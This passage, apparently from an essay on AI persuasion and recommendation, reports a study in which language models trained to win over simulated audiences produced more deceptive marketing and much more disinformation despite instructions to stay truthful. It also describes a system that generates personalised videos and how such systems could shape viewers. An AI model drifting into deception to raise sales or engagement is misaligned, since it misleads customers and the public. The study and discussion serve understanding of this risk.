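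Selecting such texts for the response they get could make them less truthful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In simulated social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. These are relative changes, so disinformation may still have been rare after nearly tripling. Real customers might also punish deception more than simulated ones did, once they had bought the product.

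*Recommendation as Generation* (2026) describes a system that makes whole videos tailored to a viewer's inferred interests. In its example, the viewer is a woman aged 25 to 34 interested in baby care and good-value shopping. One model infers what content and style would suit her, another writes instructions for each shot, and other software produces the pictures, sound and effects. The main training reward is feedback from users. Adding a reward for matching the viewer's interests raised the match score from 0.707 to 0.828, but this score doesn't measure whether the videos change what viewers want.

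A recommender that infers that a viewer likes videos of quarrels can run out of good ones to show. A system that generates videos could keep making new ones, using each viewer's reactions to improve the next. It would do some of the work of producers, who now adapt their videos to the feed. Ordinary A/B tests miss the effect of that adaptation, but a test comparing an old and a new version of a generating system would include the effect of better-made videos, because each version would make its own.
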